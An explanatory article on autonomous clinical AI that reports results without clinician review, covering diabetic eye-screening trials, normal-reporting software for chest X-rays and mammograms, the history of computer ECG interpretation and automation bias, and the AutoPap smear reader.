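# Autonomous clinical AI that reports results without clinician review

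## What does it mean for software to report a result with no clinician reading it?

Autonomous clinical AI is medical software that interprets an image or a trace, such as a photograph of the retina or an electrical recording of the heart, and delivers a result without a clinician's interpretation. The result enters the patient's record or determines the next step, such as returning in a year or seeing a specialist. Only a few products do this. Since 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised several programs that screen people with diabetes for eye disease. In Europe, one product has been certified since 2022 to report normal chest X-rays, and another was certified in September 2026 to report clearly normal screening mammograms. Most medical AI does not work this way. Sectra (2026), the Swedish imaging company that bought the maker of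 the chest X-ray product, described most AI in radiology as decision support, which helps the radiologist but does not replace any part of the reporting.

Autonomous and assistive software differ in who interprets the image. Software is assistive if a radiologist weighs its output before making the diagnosis and autonomous if nobody checks its output, regardless of how accurate it is.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors bill with, defines autonomous software in nearly the same way. Under the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, software is autonomous when it "independently generates clinically meaningful interpretations" with no physician or other qualified professional involved at the time. The appendix grades autonomy by what happens afterwards. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician accepts or rejects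 it. At Level II, the recommended action goes ahead unless someone stops it in the time allowed. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and clinicians supervise over many cases. So a family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph but refers a patient based on the software's result is still using autonomous software. The AMA divides all other software into "assistive", which supplies data, and "augmentative", which adds a score or category. Both count as assistive AI here, because a clinician makes the diagnosis.

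### What assistive software leaves to the reader

The oldest kind of assistance is computer-aided detection. These tools, on sale since the early 2000s, mark regions of an image for a doctor to inspect, and newer ones also assess how suspicious a region looks, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. The doctor still reads the whole image. Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, which the FDA cleared in 2026, highlights and labels findings in six areas of a chest X-ray, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*.

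Other software changes only the order in which scans are read. It moves a scan with a suspected emergency up the worklist or alerts a specialist, and the definition does not allow it to pass on anything else from its analysis.

The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for these products describes triage and notification. Under the federal rule behind it, which FindLaw reproduces, the device "does not remove cases from a reading queue". If the software fails to flag a scan, a person still reads it in its normal turn.

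Software can also act as a second reader. European breast screening programmes have every mammogram read twice, and software can do one of the readings or advise the people who do them. Either way, a person still looks at every image. Vara, which makes the newly certified mammogram software, presents the large German study PRAIM as the foundation for its certificate. But PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading and, as The Next Web pointed out, did not test the autonomous mode.

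Software that drafts a report for a radiologist to review and sign comes closest to autonomy, because it processes the entire image and writes out the findings. In June 2026 the FDA gave two such products for chest X-rays "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, said in the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI and Chest X-Rays* that AI can help draft reports but is not ready to sign them. If a radiologist signs the drafts without opening the images, the software is autonomous in practice, regardless of its label.

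All these tools are meant for users who could manage without them. In February 2026, when the FDA was considering a petition to exempt some of the tools from review before sale, the American College of Radiology argued that the main users should be able to interpret the images without relying on the device (*ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition*, 2026). Autonomous eye screening, by contrast, is meant for clinics where nobody on the staff can read a retinal photograph.

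### One question for everyone, or only the clear normals

In the eye-screening design, staff at a primary care clinic photograph both of a patient's retinas, and the software reports whether the patient has more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy, meaning damage from diabetes severe enough to need an eye specialist. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it reports them as ungradable. The software checks every patient for this one condition, and its intended use (the patients, equipment and purposes that the regulator has authorised) is also narrow. A 2021 FDA record for IDx-DR, the first of these systems, covers adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one model of camera, according to Innolitics' *K203629*.

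In autonomous normal reporting, the software scores each examination, reports only those it classes as normal with high confidence, and passes the rest to a radiologist. ChestLink does this for chest X-rays, removing the normal films from the radiologist's worklist. Vara's software does it for mammograms, but only in organised population screening and not for women with symptoms. Vara says around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, which explains the appeal of this approach. Radiologists' organisations have regarded it as autonomous AI since at least 2020. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America included programs that identify normal examinations in their request to the FDA that year.

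Neither design is specific to one organ. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes an English evaluation of 20,258 eye-screening episodes in which software replaced the first human grader. A person then reviewed every positive case and, as a check, a random 10% of the negative ones. This is autonomous normal reporting applied to eye screening. Scotland adopted similar automated triage in 2011, but most national eye-screening programmes have not.

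Both designs still need people to position the patient, take the image and act on a positive result. The software is of little use without that follow-up. The same review warns that screening without a working referral route will find sight-threatening disease that no one treats in time. The remaining human job is auditing, which is also partly automated. Vara's monitoring system sets each site's threshold, tracks cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when those rates leave defined limits.

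### How to score a test when nobody rereads the negatives

Any measure of accuracy needs a reference standard, the best available determination of who has the disease. This might be a panel of expert graders for an eye photograph, or a biopsy or several years of follow-up for a mammogram. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have it.

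The predictive values depend on how common the disease is. For example, a hypothetical test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have different predictive values in two places if the disease were more common in one of them.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly | 180 | 45 |
| Missed | 20 | 5 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 950 |
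| Cleared correctly | 720 | 855 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260 = 69.2% | 45/140 = 32.1% |
| Negative predictive value | 720/740 = 97.3% | 855/860 = 99.4% |

For any prevalence p, the negative predictive value equals [specificity × (1 − p)] / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]. The software is the same in both columns, but it looks safer on the right because fewer people there were ill.

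A high negative predictive value is weak evidence in screening because few of the women screened have cancer. In PRAIM, radiologists working with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. If those were all the cancers present, a program that cleared every mammogram without analysing it would have a negative predictive value of about 99.3% and a sensitivity of zero.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the operating point, which is the score above which the software calls a result "not normal". Suppose the maker of the invented test lowers that threshold until sensitivity reaches 98% and specificity falls to 50%. At 5% prevalence, the test now misses one person instead of five and raises 475 false alarms instead of 95. That would be unworkable for eye screening in primary care, because 475 healthy people would be sent to a specialist. It may be a good trade-off for autonomous normal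 reporting, because a radiologist would have had to read those 475 normal films anyway and no longer has to read the 476 examinations the software reports as normal.

Researchers ran eight European-certified eye-screening systems on the same 201,438 London encounters. The systems flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people who had no retinopathy, according to a review in Retinal Physician. Across England, by the review's calculation, the best of the eight would take 77% of encounters away from human graders and the worst would take 26%.

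Missed cases do more harm when no clinician checks the result. With triage software, a radiologist still reads the scans of the 20 people missed at 20% prevalence. If the radiologist catches 15 of them, five are wrongly told they don't have the disease. With autonomous software, all 20 are, and the next chance to find their disease comes at the next screening round or when symptoms appear. False alarms don't carry this risk, because a positive result leads to a human examination in either design.

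Missed cases are also hard to detect. A clinic that never rereads its negative results cannot calculate its own sensitivity. If it audited a random 10% of negatives, following the English pattern, it would recheck 74 of the 740 cleared records in the example and find an average of two of the 20 missed cases. At 5% prevalence, it would recheck 86 records and find an average of 0.5 missed cases. A site would need many thousands of patients before it could use an audit of that size to distinguish a moderate fall in sensitivity from chance.

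### The main systems

| System | What it reads | What it may decide alone | Where, and since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) | Retinal photographs | Whether more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy is present | United States, April 2018 |
| EyeArt | Retinal photographs | The same, and whether the disease threatens sight | United States, 2020 |
| AEYE-DS | Retinal photographs | Whether more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy is present | United States, 2022 |
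| ChestLink | Chest X-rays | That an examination is normal | Europe, 2022 |
| Vara | Screening mammograms | That an examination is clearly normal | Europe, September 2026 |

The FDA authorized IDx-DR through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no earlier equivalent. ChestLink received its certificate in the spring of 2022, as reported in *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. ChestLink and Vara both hold certificates in CE Class IIb, a medium-to-high risk class in which an independent body must assess the device. The certificate allows a company to sell the product but does not require hospitals to use it. Some countries' screening guidelines still bar autonomous reporting of mammograms.

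As of December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have cleared any software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. Sectra said in March that it would keep selling the Lithuanian-made product in Europe while seeking approvals elsewhere. The FDA's chest X-ray clearances this year went to aids for a human reader: qXR-Detect, and a DeepHealth product that finds and localises suspected abnormalities, which Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported in September. Aidoc's report-drafting software was still investigational in June, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). A company could not introduce autonomous reporting under the existing triage category either, because triage software may not remove cases from the queue. Eye software has its own category, which eCFR, the online federal code, defines as software that evaluates eye images "for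 diagnostic screening to identify retinal diseases or conditions", with no mention of a reader.

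## What did earlier machine readers of heart traces and cervical smears teach?

Computers were reading medical traces and slides long before the first eye-screening program reached a clinic. Most electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, print a diagnosis along with the trace. A physician then has to confirm or correct it, a step called the overread. This makes the ECG program formally assistive, but the overread is sometimes late or cursory, and the machine's diagnosis may then be the one that guides treatment. AutoPap, an automated reader of cervical smears, had more explicit independence. From 1998 the FDA allowed it to set aside up to a quarter of slides without any human looking at them.

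### How the older programs read a trace

A standard ECG shows the heart's activity from twelve angles, or leads. The older programs measure the heart rate, the intervals within each beat, the size and direction of the waves, and the height of the ST segment (the stretch just after the main spike) above the baseline. They compare these values with fixed thresholds and print the matching labels. Emergency Medicine Cases, a teaching site for emergency doctors, notes that these programs can't compare a trace with the patient's earlier ones and don't take the patient into account.

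Fixed thresholds cause ECG programs both to miss disease and to report disease that isn't there. In atrial fibrillation, the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, which produces irregularly spaced beats and fine waves along the baseline. A Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* describes a 71-year-old man with this condition. At a local health check, the ECG program apparently missed both signs and printed a milder diagnosis, and the man was given a follow-up appointment a year later. The task force knew of several patients who had gone untreated for years after similar misses, although it found that the programs over-diagnose more often than they under-diagnose. In a 2025 study, *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, about 39% of 526 automatic readings were wrong. The device missed more than 22%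 of patients whose trace showed ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and falsely reported signs of it in 16%.

Errors like these are why physicians have to overread computer interpretations of ECGs. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues cite recommendations that a physician should check every one. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025) compared the machine's text with the physician's final version for 159,630 ECGs from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Physicians changed 31.3% of the reports. Any difference in wording counted, so this is not an error rate, but many edits were substantial. In the reports they edited, physicians deleted "anterior infarct", a label for heart-attack damage, 44.6% of the times it appeared.

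The share of reports that physicians changed fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that better software may be the reason, but their yearly counts support this only in part. One version of the program handled most of the traces from 2015 to 2020, and during those years the share fell from 47.6% to 21.7%. Much of that drop must have another cause, such as different readers, different patients, or the way the researchers sampled the reports. A correction rate can also fall because doctors stop checking. Physicians with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, against 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years, which suggests that corrections depend on the reader as well as the software.

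### Treatment that starts from the printout

An ECG machine prints its diagnosis with the trace. For chest pain, the American Heart Association recommends an ECG within ten minutes of arrival and an immediate check by a clinician. That clinician is usually an emergency doctor, and a cardiologist's official reading may come much later, after treatment has begun. Until then, the doctor who ordered the test has to decide what to do with the machine's diagnosis.

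Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, on which the computer had reported atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 patients. The physicians who ordered the ECGs corrected the error for 290 of those patients, about three-quarters, but not for the other 92. Thirty-nine patients received inappropriate treatment, including drugs to control the rhythm and anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Ninety had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the false reading.

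*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise in Swedish primary care and found a lower error rate, so the software may have improved. Of 988 computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter, 89 were wrong. Physicians failed to correct 36 of those errors (40%), and 12 patients received anticoagulants they should not have had. In the older study, physicians failed to correct the error for 24% of the affected patients. One figure counts errors and the other counts patients, and the settings differed, so the gap may not mean much, but it gives no sign that doctors had become better at catching the computer's mistakes. Neither study counted the cases of atrial fibrillation that the computer missed.

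One reason a trained doctor may leave a wrong diagnosis in place is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes this as a tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. Novotny and colleagues tested for it in ECG reading with 30 junior doctors at a Czech hospital, half of them training in cardiology. Each doctor read the same 100 traces three times, with four weeks between rounds. One round had no suggested diagnosis, another had a single suggestion that the researchers had deliberately made wrong on half the traces, and the last had four suggestions, one of them correct.

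When the single suggestion was wrong, the cardiology trainees agreed with it 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups did worse than they had with no suggestion. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The doctors did better with four suggestions than with none, but the list always included the right answer, which no real machine can guarantee. They also had no patient history, and half the single suggestions were wrong, an error rate that may not match any machine in use. Still, Tsai and colleagues found a similar effect in a smaller experiment in 2003, in which incorrect computer advice influenced 30 residents reading 23 traces.

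A wrong computer diagnosis can affect treatment even when the doctor reads the trace correctly. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents read one ECG after a short case description, and some of their copies carried a false computer diagnosis of acute ischaemia. The false diagnosis made no significant difference to how they interpreted the trace, but 30% of the residents who received it recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the rest. The study used only one ECG, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, counting only the wrong reports that doctors fail to correct understates the harm wrong reports do.

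Many doctors say they ignore the printout, but the experiments suggest that this is difficult. In a 2025 interview study, *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most of the clinicians did not trust current programs, and several recalled being taught to disregard them.

### Can a "normal" printout wait?

A false "normal" is the error that matters most for autonomous normal reporting, and unlike a false alarm, it gives a doctor nothing to disagree with. Emergency departments have argued about false normals for years because staff interrupt doctors to show them each new ECG, and the interruptions themselves cause mistakes.

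Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, collected 855 ECGs from patients arriving at a North Carolina emergency department. The computer classified 222 as normal, and cardiologists disagreed with it on 13. Two emergency physicians reviewed those 13, and one of them would have changed one patient's care, by finding that patient a bed immediately. The researchers put the negative predictive value at 99% and suggested that it might be safe to stop having physicians review normal printouts.

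Larger studies gave similar results. Deutsch, Poroksy and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of Computer-interpreted "Normal" and "Otherwise Normal" ECG*, checked 2,275 such printouts in Massachusetts for ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), the type of heart attack that doctors recognise by a raised ST segment and treat by reopening the artery at once. Cardiologists disagreed with the computer on 74 traces but found no STEMI. In Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues (2024), *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*, care changed for three of 1,051 patients with a normal printout. Two went urgently for catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries, and one went to the resuscitation area. A 2022 study by Winters and colleagues was less reassuring. According to Clay Smith's summary, cardiologists found clinically significant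 differences in 60 of 989 normal printouts. Holmes, Winters and Bing nonetheless defended the work in *In response to "Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG"* (2022).

The best-known critics write for Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, a teaching site on emergency ECGs. In an early post, they objected that 222 normal traces were far too few. A bigger problem is that all these studies start from normal printouts, most of which come from people who are not having a heart attack. In *Four patients with chest pain and 'normal' ECG*, McLaren describes his own group's study, which started from patients who had heart attacks. Over seven years, 394 emergency patients had a blocked or narrowed artery that needed urgent treatment. The computer had labelled the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" for 16 of them (4.1%).

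These results are compatible because McLaren's 4.1% is a miss rate, while the other studies in effect measure negative predictive value, which is high whenever few people are ill. Even a small failure rate adds up in a busy hospital. The Massachusetts department sees about 8,000 people a year with chest pain, and roughly 40% of its triage ECGs come out normal or otherwise normal. If care needed to change as often as in the Langlois-Carbonneau study, about nine of those patients a year would be waiting when they should not be. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from another hospital and is based on three patients.

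The reference standard is also in dispute. Most of the reassuring studies compare the computer with a cardiologist, who may miss the same subtle signs on the same trace. McLaren's *Chest pain and computer ‘normal’ ECG. Wait for troponin?* describes a 68-year-old woman from the Langlois-Carbonneau study who had an emergency catheterisation and a final diagnosis of STEMI. The cardiologist who read her ECG without knowing the outcome had called it normal, so by that standard the computer was right. McLaren argues that the test should be what happened to the patient, and he seems to have the better case on this point. Deutsch and colleagues partly meet the objection, because they also checked discharge diagnoses and found no heart attacks. But they did not follow patients after the visit or look for blocked arteries that fail to produce the classic ST elevation.

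A normal label can also hide conditions other than heart attacks. McLaren (2024) gives examples of patients whose ECGs were labelled normal despite dangerously high potassium or one of two rhythm disorders, Wolff-Parkinson-White and Brugada syndrome.

Deutsch and colleagues would let a normal ECG wait until a doctor sees the patient, but they explicitly do not want doctors to stop reading it. So even the evidence in favour of trusting the printout is mostly about delaying the doctor's reading, and has little bearing on doing without it.

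### Are neural networks better?

The newer ECG programs learn patterns from large collections of traces instead of using hand-written thresholds. Critics of the "normal" printout are enthusiastic about one of them, Queen of Hearts, which looks for blocked arteries, including blockages that don't cause the classic ST elevation. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”*, Karim, Helseth and colleagues (2025) ran it on traces from 42 patients with proven blockages, each of whom had at least one ECG that the older programs had called normal. Queen of Hearts detected the heart attack on the first ECG in 34 of the 42.

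This comparison is lopsided. Most of the cases came from the blog, which featured them because an older program had failed and Stephen Smith, the blog's founder, had recognised the blockage. One of the authors works for the software's maker. Everyone in the sample had a heart attack, so it can't show how often the software raises a false alarm. In six of the 42 patients, the software ruled out a blockage on the first ECG with high confidence. An earlier validation study, which Karim and colleagues cite, is more informative. At the same specificity of 97.7%, the software detected 66% of blockages and the standard ST-elevation criteria detected 33%. That is a large improvement, but the software still missed about a third of blockages.

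Chiu and colleagues also cite evidence that neural-network reports need fewer major edits than those of an older commercial program. But they call physician oversight indispensable, and neither their paper nor Karim's describes a neural-network ECG reader permitted to report without a physician's overread. Better accuracy on hard cases would help justify such permission, but the argument still lacks a trial in ordinary consecutive patients, with follow-up of the people the software clears.

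### AutoPap and results released by rule

AutoPap got permission to read some cervical smears without a human reader. Technicians examine the cells in these smears under a microscope for cancer and its precursors, and most slides are negative. The FDA first approved the machine for quality control, to recheck slides that technicians had already called negative. NeoPath, the manufacturer, then asked the FDA to approve it as the first reader. An FDA advisory panel rejected the request in September 1996, and the company returned with prospective data from about 31,500 slides, according to Citeline's *In Brief*. The panel then voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, according to The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*.

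The machine ranked slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells. According to the approval text, which Beudamed reproduces, it could identify up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review, so no person would read them. It also had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use the machine on slides they had designated high risk, and trained staff had to run it under a qualified supervisor. At first it could read only conventionally prepared smears. A later approval, which PubAnnotation reproduces, added a second type of slide and kept the same percentages.

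Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* reported that, in a study of more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, AutoPap was more accurate overall than current practice and reduced both missed disease and false alarms. That result reflects the combined effect of leaving some slides unread and giving others an extra review. The machine could miss an abnormal slide in the unread quarter but send another back for a second look that catches the disease. This could improve results for patients as a group without helping the woman whose slide went unread.

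The FDA defines newer AI systems in this field more cautiously, as aids that select areas of a digital slide for a human reader to interpret.

Laboratories also release some routine blood results automatically, which is called autoverification. Typically, software releases a result if it falls within preset limits and the analyser has reported no fault. Otherwise, it holds the result for a member of staff. The laboratory is expected to test these rules first. Rice Lab's checklist for introducing a new test, for example, includes autoverification testing alongside checks on calculations, staff training and quality control. Autoverification is a weaker precedent than AutoPap because the software releases only a measurement, such as a potassium level, and a clinician still has to decide what it means for the patient, whereas AutoPap's "no further review" was itself the interpretation.

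### Was the ECG autonomous all along?

Even if doctors often sign off the printout without really checking it, the correction figures don't support the argument that medicine has had autonomous diagnosis for decades. Physicians changed almost a third of the reports at Cedars-Sinai. In the Bogun study, the overread was unreliable but still much better than leaving that software unchecked, as it reduced the number of patients left with a false diagnosis from 382 to 92.

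For those 92 patients, though, the computer had in effect made the diagnosis, without any of the limits that the FDA put on AutoPap. Nobody had capped the share of cases it could settle or excluded the patients at highest risk, because a physician was supposed to settle every case. A program that over-diagnoses is much more tolerable if someone reliably removes the false diagnoses. An unchanged report looks the same whether the physician studied the trace or barely glanced at it, so the records don't show whether that happened.

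A nominal overread is probably safer than the same program running alone, but it may well be worse than software that its maker has tested alone, restricted to cases it handles well and audited in use. None of these ECG studies compared a nominal overread with software used in that way. The nearest evidence is McLaren's 16 patients with falsely normal printouts, where in most cases the human check did not promptly catch what the computer had missed. Emergency physicians recognised the heart attack in real time in six patients, who reached the catheterisation laboratory in an average of 80 minutes. The other ten took an average of 238 minutes. Their heart attacks may have been harder to see, so the physicians' attention may not explain the whole difference.

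## How does autonomous diabetic eye screening work, and what did its trials show?

Unlike the ECG programs, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) went into use without a physician to check its results, so its maker had to test how well the software performed on its own before the FDA would authorise it.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. The vessels first develop tiny bulges (microaneurysms) and may then bleed or leak fatty deposits (exudates). In the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow. At any stage, fluid can collect at the centre of the retina and cause swelling (macular oedema). The early stages are the most treatable but often cause no symptoms, so screening has to include people who think their eyes are fine.

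### From the camera to the result

An IDx-DR examination starts with a member of the clinic's staff taking two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) recruited operators who had never photographed an eye and gave them four hours of training. According to the FDA's decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, trainees also had to document that they had successfully photographed ten people.

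The clinic's computer sends the photographs to the company's server, where an image-quality algorithm checks them first. Separate detectors assess whether the right part of the retina is in view and whether the focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If the photographs fail, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and tries up to three more times. If those attempts also fail, the result is "insufficient quality".

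In the trial, 64.7% of participants needed only one set of photographs, and 76.4% needed no drops to dilate their pupils. Another 19.7% succeeded on their fourth set, the first after dilation, so most people who needed drops needed only one more set after receiving them.

Once the photographs pass, the diagnostic algorithm searches them for the lesions that eye doctors look for, with separate detectors for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates. Most of these detectors are neural networks trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. The microaneurysm detector uses an older method that compares the image with a bank of features at several scales. A separately trained algorithm then combines the detectors' outputs into one result for the patient, using a threshold the maker fixed in advance.

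Abràmoff and colleagues argue that this design lowers the risk of racial bias, because a haemorrhage is a sign of retinopathy in anyone. They found no significant effect of race, ethnicity, age or sex on sensitivity. That is mildly reassuring, but only 198 people in the trial had the disease, too few to reveal a moderate difference between groups.

Patients who test positive are referred. Those who test negative should be tested again later, and the American Academy of Ophthalmology recommends yearly follow-up for people with no retinopathy or only mild disease. A patient whose photographs remain unusable needs an immediate retest or a referral, because cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy may be the cause.

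The boundary between the two results comes from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale, which researchers use to grade retinopathy by the lesions present. Levels 10 to 20 mean no disease or mild disease. Level 35 or higher in either eye counts as more than mild, and so does macular oedema at any level.

### The 2018 trial

Between January and July 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care clinics in the United States. None had been diagnosed with retinopathy or reported lasting visual symptoms. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the study, and Abràmoff was a shareholder, director and employee of the company. To limit IDx's influence, an outside contractor locked the software and denied the company access to it until the data were final. The clinics' staff did not see the results, so the trial measured only accuracy and could not show whether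 a positive result leads to treatment or saves sight.

Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people at higher risk, mainly those with poorly controlled blood sugar, to get enough diseased patients to estimate sensitivity. This practice, called enrichment, supplied 319 of the 819 people in the final analysis and 101 of the 198 with more-than-mild disease. By those counts, about 32% of the enriched group had the disease, compared with 19% of the others.

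The reference standard came from a reading centre in Wisconsin that grades retinal images for major drug trials. Certified photographers dilated each participant's pupils and took four stereoscopic pairs of photographs per eye, covering more than twice the area that the software analysed. Three experienced readers graded the photographs, and the majority decided the final grade. The photographers also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which measures retinal thickness and reveals swelling that a photograph may not show. None of the readers knew the software's result.

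| Software's result | More-than-mild disease | No disease or mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The raw figures are a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The main published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model. The model corrects specificity for enrichment, but the researchers planned no such correction for sensitivity, although the FDA's summary describes one. If enrichment brought in people with more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, sensitivity in an ordinary clinic could be somewhat lower.

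Abràmoff and colleagues say that the software exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Both estimates were above the targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%. The specificity result is more certain, because the lower end of its interval, 88.3%, is well above the target. The trial's formal hypothesis test had to rule out lower values than the targets, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity.

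The software cleared 581 people, of whom 25 (about one in 23) had the disease. At the 19% prevalence of the unenriched group, the model's figures would give about one in 30. The software flagged 238 people, of whom 65 (27%) did not have disease severe enough to need referral.

Most of the missed disease was at the lowest severity level that counts. The software flagged everyone at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, and 28 of the 29 with significant macular oedema on the photographs. So at least 24 of the 25 missed patients had level 35 disease without significant macular oedema on the photographs. This is the trial's most reassuring result, but it rests on few severe cases. Detecting all 16 proliferative cases is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 79%.

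The software was less reliable for swelling that showed on the OCT scan, flagging 16 of 19 people. The expert readers identified only six of those 19 from their own photographs. The software probably flagged most of these patients because they had other signs of retinopathy, rather than because it detected swelling that the experts couldn't see. With OCT findings included in the definition of disease, sensitivity was 85.9%.

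### The people without a result

The main accuracy figures leave out 73 people who completed the study. For 33 of them, the software could not produce a result even after the full series of retakes. It produced a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 people whom the reading centre graded.

Ten of those 33 people had more-than-mild disease. The FDA's instructions would require a clinic to retest or refer all 33, so the ten are not misses in the ordinary sense. If the clinic referred all 33, 183 of the 208 people with more-than-mild disease (88.0%) would reach a specialist, but only 556 of the 644 people without it (86.3%) would avoid a referral.

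The other 40 had no complete grading from the reading centre, so the software's results for them can't be checked. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which it was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with an interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, and specificity fell to 89.8%. Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary describes the calculation differently, saying it assumed that 35 ungraded people all had the disease. The paper's version fits the numbers better, because specificity would not have fallen if every ungraded person had the disease.

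The software is very unlikely to have been wrong about all 40, so 80.7% is better read as a lower limit than as an estimate. Still, the 73 people left out were not a random sample. Nearly half had a cloudy lens or one that could not be graded, compared with about a tenth of those analysed. Black participants made up 46.6% of those left out and 28.2% of those analysed. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but comparing those two shares directly suggests that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

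A smaller study tested whether the result depends on who takes the photographs. Twenty-four participants, half of whom had the disease, each went through the full examination ten times, with three operators and two cameras. All ten results were the same for 23 participants, and one of the ten differed for the other participant. A second examination on the same day would therefore probably not correct most of the trial's errors.

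### Why 97% in the laboratory became 87% in the clinic

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached about 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues expected lower sensitivity in the clinic, partly because the trial's reference standard was much harder to match.

In the laboratory study, the experts graded the same photographs that the software analysed, so missing a haemorrhage just outside the frame did not count against the software. In the trial, the reading centre's wider photographs could show that haemorrhage, and the software's result counted as a miss. Macular oedema had a similar effect, because experts can only infer swelling from nearby exudates in a single flat photograph but can see the thickening itself in a stereoscopic pair.

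The software also analysed worse photographs. Staff with four hours' training took them, while experienced photographers took the ones used for the reference standard. Finally, the researchers enrolled patients before anyone knew what their retinas looked like. Laboratory collections often contain an unrepresentative mix of patients, which can make a test look better than it is.

The paper does not estimate how much each cause contributed to the gap. Some of the gap would remain for any person or software limited to the same four photographs, so better software could not close it entirely. Missed disease is just as bad for the patient whatever the cause, so the trial's 87% is the relevant figure for a clinic. The gap is also a reason to be wary of any eye-screening accuracy figure based on comparison with experts who had only the same images as the software.

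### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

EyeArt, from the Californian company Eyenuk, also uses two photographs of each eye. According to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, it combines several neural networks trained on 375,000 images and returns a result within 60 seconds. Unlike IDx-DR, it gives a separate result for each eye. It also reports whether the disease is vision-threatening, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema.

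Eli Ipp and colleagues published EyeArt's main trial in 2021. They enrolled 942 people at 15 American centres, and 893 completed the study, according to Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy*. The centres were six primary care clinics, six general eye clinics and three retina clinics. Without dilation, EyeArt's sensitivity for more-than-mild disease was 96% and its specificity 88%. It graded 97.4% of eyes once dilation was allowed for those that needed it.

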